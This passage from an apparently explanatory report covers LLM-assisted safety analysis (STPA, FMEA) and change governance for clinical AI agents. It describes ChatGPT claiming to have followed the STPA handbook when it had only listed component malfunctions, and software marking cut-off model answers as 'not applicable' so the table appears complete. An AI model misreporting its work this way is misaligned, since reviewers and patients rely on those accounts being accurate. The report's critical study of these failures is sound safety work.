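An LLM is a cheaper source of second opinions, but early attempts went badly. Thomas (2024), in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, gave ChatGPT the STPA handbook and asked for the losses and hazards of a satellite. It listed component malfunctions but claimed to have followed the handbook. Getting two acceptable hazards took two hours and 22 prompts, which Thomas estimated would take a trained person 10 to 20 minutes. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found that ChatGPT and Gemini, working alone, failed to use systems thinking or follow up on their earlier answers.

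Those models are now out of date, but Thomas's analysis of the human reviewer as a controller still applies. One of the reviewer's UCAs is accepting results that are wrong or incomplete. A likely cause is that the model produces so much so quickly that the reviewer only skims for obvious mistakes.

#### A tool that analysed itself

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (July 2026) tries to prevent omissions by having ordinary software set the structure instead of the LLM. The software creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and UCA type, and the LLM must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. The software also creates a constraint slot for each UCA. If automatic checks find errors, the software won't export a PDF or email the report unless an engineer records a reason.

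The researchers then had the tool analyse itself. They had derived eight rules about record-keeping and security, such as logging every model call, from an STPA of such tools, in addition to 21 rules for the analysis itself. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together rediscovered all eight from a description of the tool, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini found three.

In another test, the researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, such as invented citations, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. The 21 rules improved the average score from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had almost no effect.

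Other results were weaker. In an early run, the tool seemed to find all eight record-keeping and security topics only when it had the full set of rules. The paper reports that this effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with less randomness. The weaker pair of models then found six topics with no rules and three with the full set. The measure was also crude. It searched the text for keywords, so longer analyses tended to score higher.

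On three conventional systems, Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 183 unsafe control actions (UCAs) per system, while GPT-4o listed 45. The paper doesn't show which model's lists were better, because no independent safety engineers have scored them.

A table with every slot filled can also look complete when it isn't. When another model's answers were cut off in eight slots, the software marked those slots "not applicable". The log shows what happened, but someone reading only the table might think an analyst had considered those cases and dismissed them.

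#### Finding failures and rating them

*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs could add to an existing expert analysis. Two earlier expert studies of the Radiation Planning Assistant, which automates radiotherapy planning, had found 68 and 290 failure modes. Physicists, software developers and quality engineers then used four LLMs to look for more, choosing their own prompts.

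The models produced 190 candidates. The team removed 44 as irrelevant or meaningless and 67 as duplicates, leaving 79 new ones. Only three exceeded the study's threshold for high risk, but they are useful. In these, staff might skip a quality check because they think the software has done it, leave a check to somebody else, or never assign anyone to validate the outlines that the software draws on the scan. Two groups of users in South Africa found such lapses plausible, though they said they had safeguards.

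The models scored the failures poorly. Their average risk priority number was 110, compared with 36 from the experts. They also ranked the failures differently from the experts, with an agreement score of 0.53, when random ordering would give 0.5.

The study had no comparison group of experts who searched again without LLMs, and such a group might also have found something new. The top-ranked failure closely resembles one from an earlier study, but the researchers count it as new because it has a different cause. So the models added useful ideas under expert guidance, but it's unclear how much of the result was due to the models.

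SAFARI, Wu and colleagues' benchmark of 3,000 cases from carmakers, also found problems with the models' ratings. The models often left out details that affect the risk, such as a slope or the distance to the car ahead. They also misjudged whether a driver could avoid the harm. In one case, a car was already slowing down with a pedestrian 33 metres ahead. Experts rated it easy to control, but the model rated it very hard, which raised the safety level from B to D.

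For comparison, Wu and colleagues wrote a simple program with a few fixed rules. It beat 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt on controllability and 5 of the 18 on the final safety level. The models included GPT-5.5, so their age doesn't fully explain the results.

#### What an analyst can hand over

The evidence supports using an LLM to suggest failure modes, UCAs and causes, as long as someone who knows the work reads the suggestions. Ordinary software is enough to check that every UCA has a constraint and that no slot is empty. The evidence doesn't support letting an LLM rate risks, decide that a slot doesn't apply or approve the result. Newer models may be better at these tasks, but a hospital should compare their ratings with its own clinicians' ratings before relying on them.

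The team should probably make its own list first, so that the model's suggestions don't limit what people consider. The experts in the study by Nair and colleagues did not review the models' scores while agreeing on their own. This precaution was sensible but weak, because the same experts had earlier asked the models for those scores. The team also needs time to read the output. At five minutes each, 183 UCAs would take about 15 hours. Analysts who paste real letters or logs into an outside model may cause the kind of disclosure they are trying to prevent.

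### When to reopen the analysis

A change doesn't usually require starting again. The team can return to the earliest step that the change affects and follow the consequences from there. These are invented examples for the referral agent:

| What happened | Where to start | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | Assumptions and control structure, then causes and tests | The new model drops details that the old one kept |
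| The agent gets a new tool | Control structure, with four new UCA slots per command | A tool that cancels appointments could cancel the wrong patient's |
| The agent gets a new data source | Losses and data flows | Social workers' notes reveal where a patient is hiding from a violent partner |
| An incident causes harm | The first link that was missing or failed | A letter reached the wrong clinic although someone had confirmed the address |
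| Someone catches a near miss | The same as for an incident | A clinician notices another patient's allergy in a draft |

After an incident or near miss, the team should first check whether the analysis already includes the unsafe action and its cause. If it does, a control failed or was never put in place. If it doesn't, the analysis has a gap, and the team should look for similar gaps in related parts of the analysis. For example, if a referral includes an allergy from another patient's record, staff may have wrongly believed that the context window was empty at the start of each referral.

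Near misses are only useful if people report them. A clinician who corrects a draft letter without reporting the error has protected one patient, but nobody else learns of it. The approval screen could ask her to select a reason with one click whenever she rejects or changes a letter.

Some changes happen unannounced. Letters may slowly get longer, or clinicians may begin using the agent for an untested kind of referral. The hospital could run a small fixed set of test letters every week to detect sudden changes in behaviour, and schedule a review of the assumptions even if nothing seems to have happened.

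### How Hyperscribe's developers check changes

Hyperscribe is an agent that listens to a consultation and updates the patient's electronic record. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developer, Canvas Medical, tests every proposed change on a set of cases before release. Twenty clinicians wrote scoring criteria for 823 cases, most of them from real consultations. For each version, the agent writes ten notes per case and an LLM scores them against the criteria.

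The team tested seven versions. The first four had median scores between 83% and 84%, even though the developers had changed the prompts and the way the agent detected instructions. The fifth used newer models and had a median of 94.7%. The model update changed the scores far more than the developers' own edits had, and a hospital can't assume that the next update will also improve them.

Clinicians spent 919 hours preparing the cases and criteria. After that, testing each version cost about $3,600, so repeating the test is affordable.

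The developers also collected 107 comments from clinicians over three months. One clinician reported that the agent had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The developers traced this to a vague instruction about who was speaking, rewrote it and changed the speech recognition service. Complaints of this kind then fell to two. Clinicians also reported that they couldn't stop a paused recording, a problem that scoring the written notes would not detect. The share of comments reporting errors fell from 78.6% in September to 30.0% in December.

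That fall depends on who comments, so it doesn't measure an error rate, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that keen early users may be overrepresented. Four of the nine researchers work for Canvas Medical, which paid for the study. The real cases came from only 168 patients, so they are less varied than 823 cases might suggest.

A median score can also hide a rare but serious error. The team's table for classifying investigations lists "Cross-patient data contamination (root cause unclear)" as its example of a complex problem. The paper gives no further details. In the referral agent's analysis this would be H-3, a false or misplaced entry in a record, and it should reopen the analysis immediately, however good the median score. A hospital could copy Canvas Medical's process but add a separate pass mark for each serious hazard.

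### One model update, step by step

Suppose the referral agent's supplier announces that it will replace the model in 30 days. The new model does better on medical benchmarks. It also has web search, which is on by default and runs on the supplier's servers.

The team starts with the control structure, because the search is a new command. The search doesn't pass through the gateway, so the team could no longer assume that every tool call does. The agent could put a patient's name and diagnosis into a search, and no existing rule would stop it. The team has the supplier switch the search off for the hospital, then checks that it is off by asking the agent about a fact that appears only on a web page the hospital controls.

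The losses, hazards and existing UCAs can stay as they are, because none of them depends on which model the agent uses. The causes may have changed, so the team runs the new model on the 300 surgical letters it used before:

| Error | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| The letter misspells the GP's name | 12 | 1 |
| The letter omits a blood thinner | 0 | 2 |

Either of the two new errors, each an omitted blood thinner, could kill someone, but a hospital that looked only at the total would install the new model because errors fell from 12 to 3. If the models were equally likely to omit a blood thinner, two such errors would both come from the new model about a quarter of the time, so the test doesn't prove that the new model is more likely to omit one. The team can act without that proof because it can see from the two letters that the new model writes shorter letters and leaves out drugs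 it treats as irrelevant.

The team uses ordinary software to copy the medication list into every letter, which would help with either model. It then repeats the test on the same letters and on 300 new ones, because a fix that works on the original letters may fail on others. The security team repeats all its attacks on the new model.

One clinic then tries the new model for two weeks. Its clinicians need to know about the change, since they may have learned to look for the old model's mistakes. If the trial goes well, the Clinical Safety Officer approves that version by name and date.

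All this may take longer than 30 days, so the contract should let the hospital keep the old model until it has finished testing. Otherwise staff may have to write the surgical letters themselves for a while, which could delay some referrals. The team should plan for that before the supplier's announcement.

### When people mistake a finished analysis for a safe system

All these documents could make people less careful. Kroll and colleagues criticise "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", such as audits and paperwork whose effect on safety nobody has considered. They warn that organisations can come to treat risk management as an end in itself. One of their examples is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that led to several deaths and injuries in the 1980s. People ignored or discounted the incidents because they were overconfident in the machine's design and had assessed its risks poorly.

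Knowing about a hazard isn't enough either. Before the Challenger shuttle exploded, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the rubber seals could fail. A hospital could likewise have a thorough entry in its hazard log about letters that omit blood thinners and still send the letters. The log might even do harm if a manager takes its length as a sign that someone has dealt with everything in it.

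The objection is right that a written constraint protects nobody until software or a person enforces it. But if the hospital refused to analyse the agent, it would probably rely on the supplier's benchmark scores, which are even less informative about its own patients, so the false assurance would remain.

It is better to specify in the approval what it covers. For the referral agent, it might read: "Approved for knee and skin referrals with this model version until 1 March. Staff have not yet tested the rule about delivery confirmations." A reviewer can also ask what changed because of the analysis. In this example, the clinician's approval now applies only to the exact text of the letter, and held letters have a time limit. If months of meetings haven't changed any rule, screen or permission, the analysis was probably just a formality.

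Renewing an approval can also become routine, if someone does it every year without reviewing the analysis. The gateway could block every call once the approval has expired or the model version has changed, so that someone would have to decide whether to continue. But a sudden stop would delay urgent referrals, so the gateway should warn staff weeks before the approval expires, and staff must be ready to write the letters themselves.
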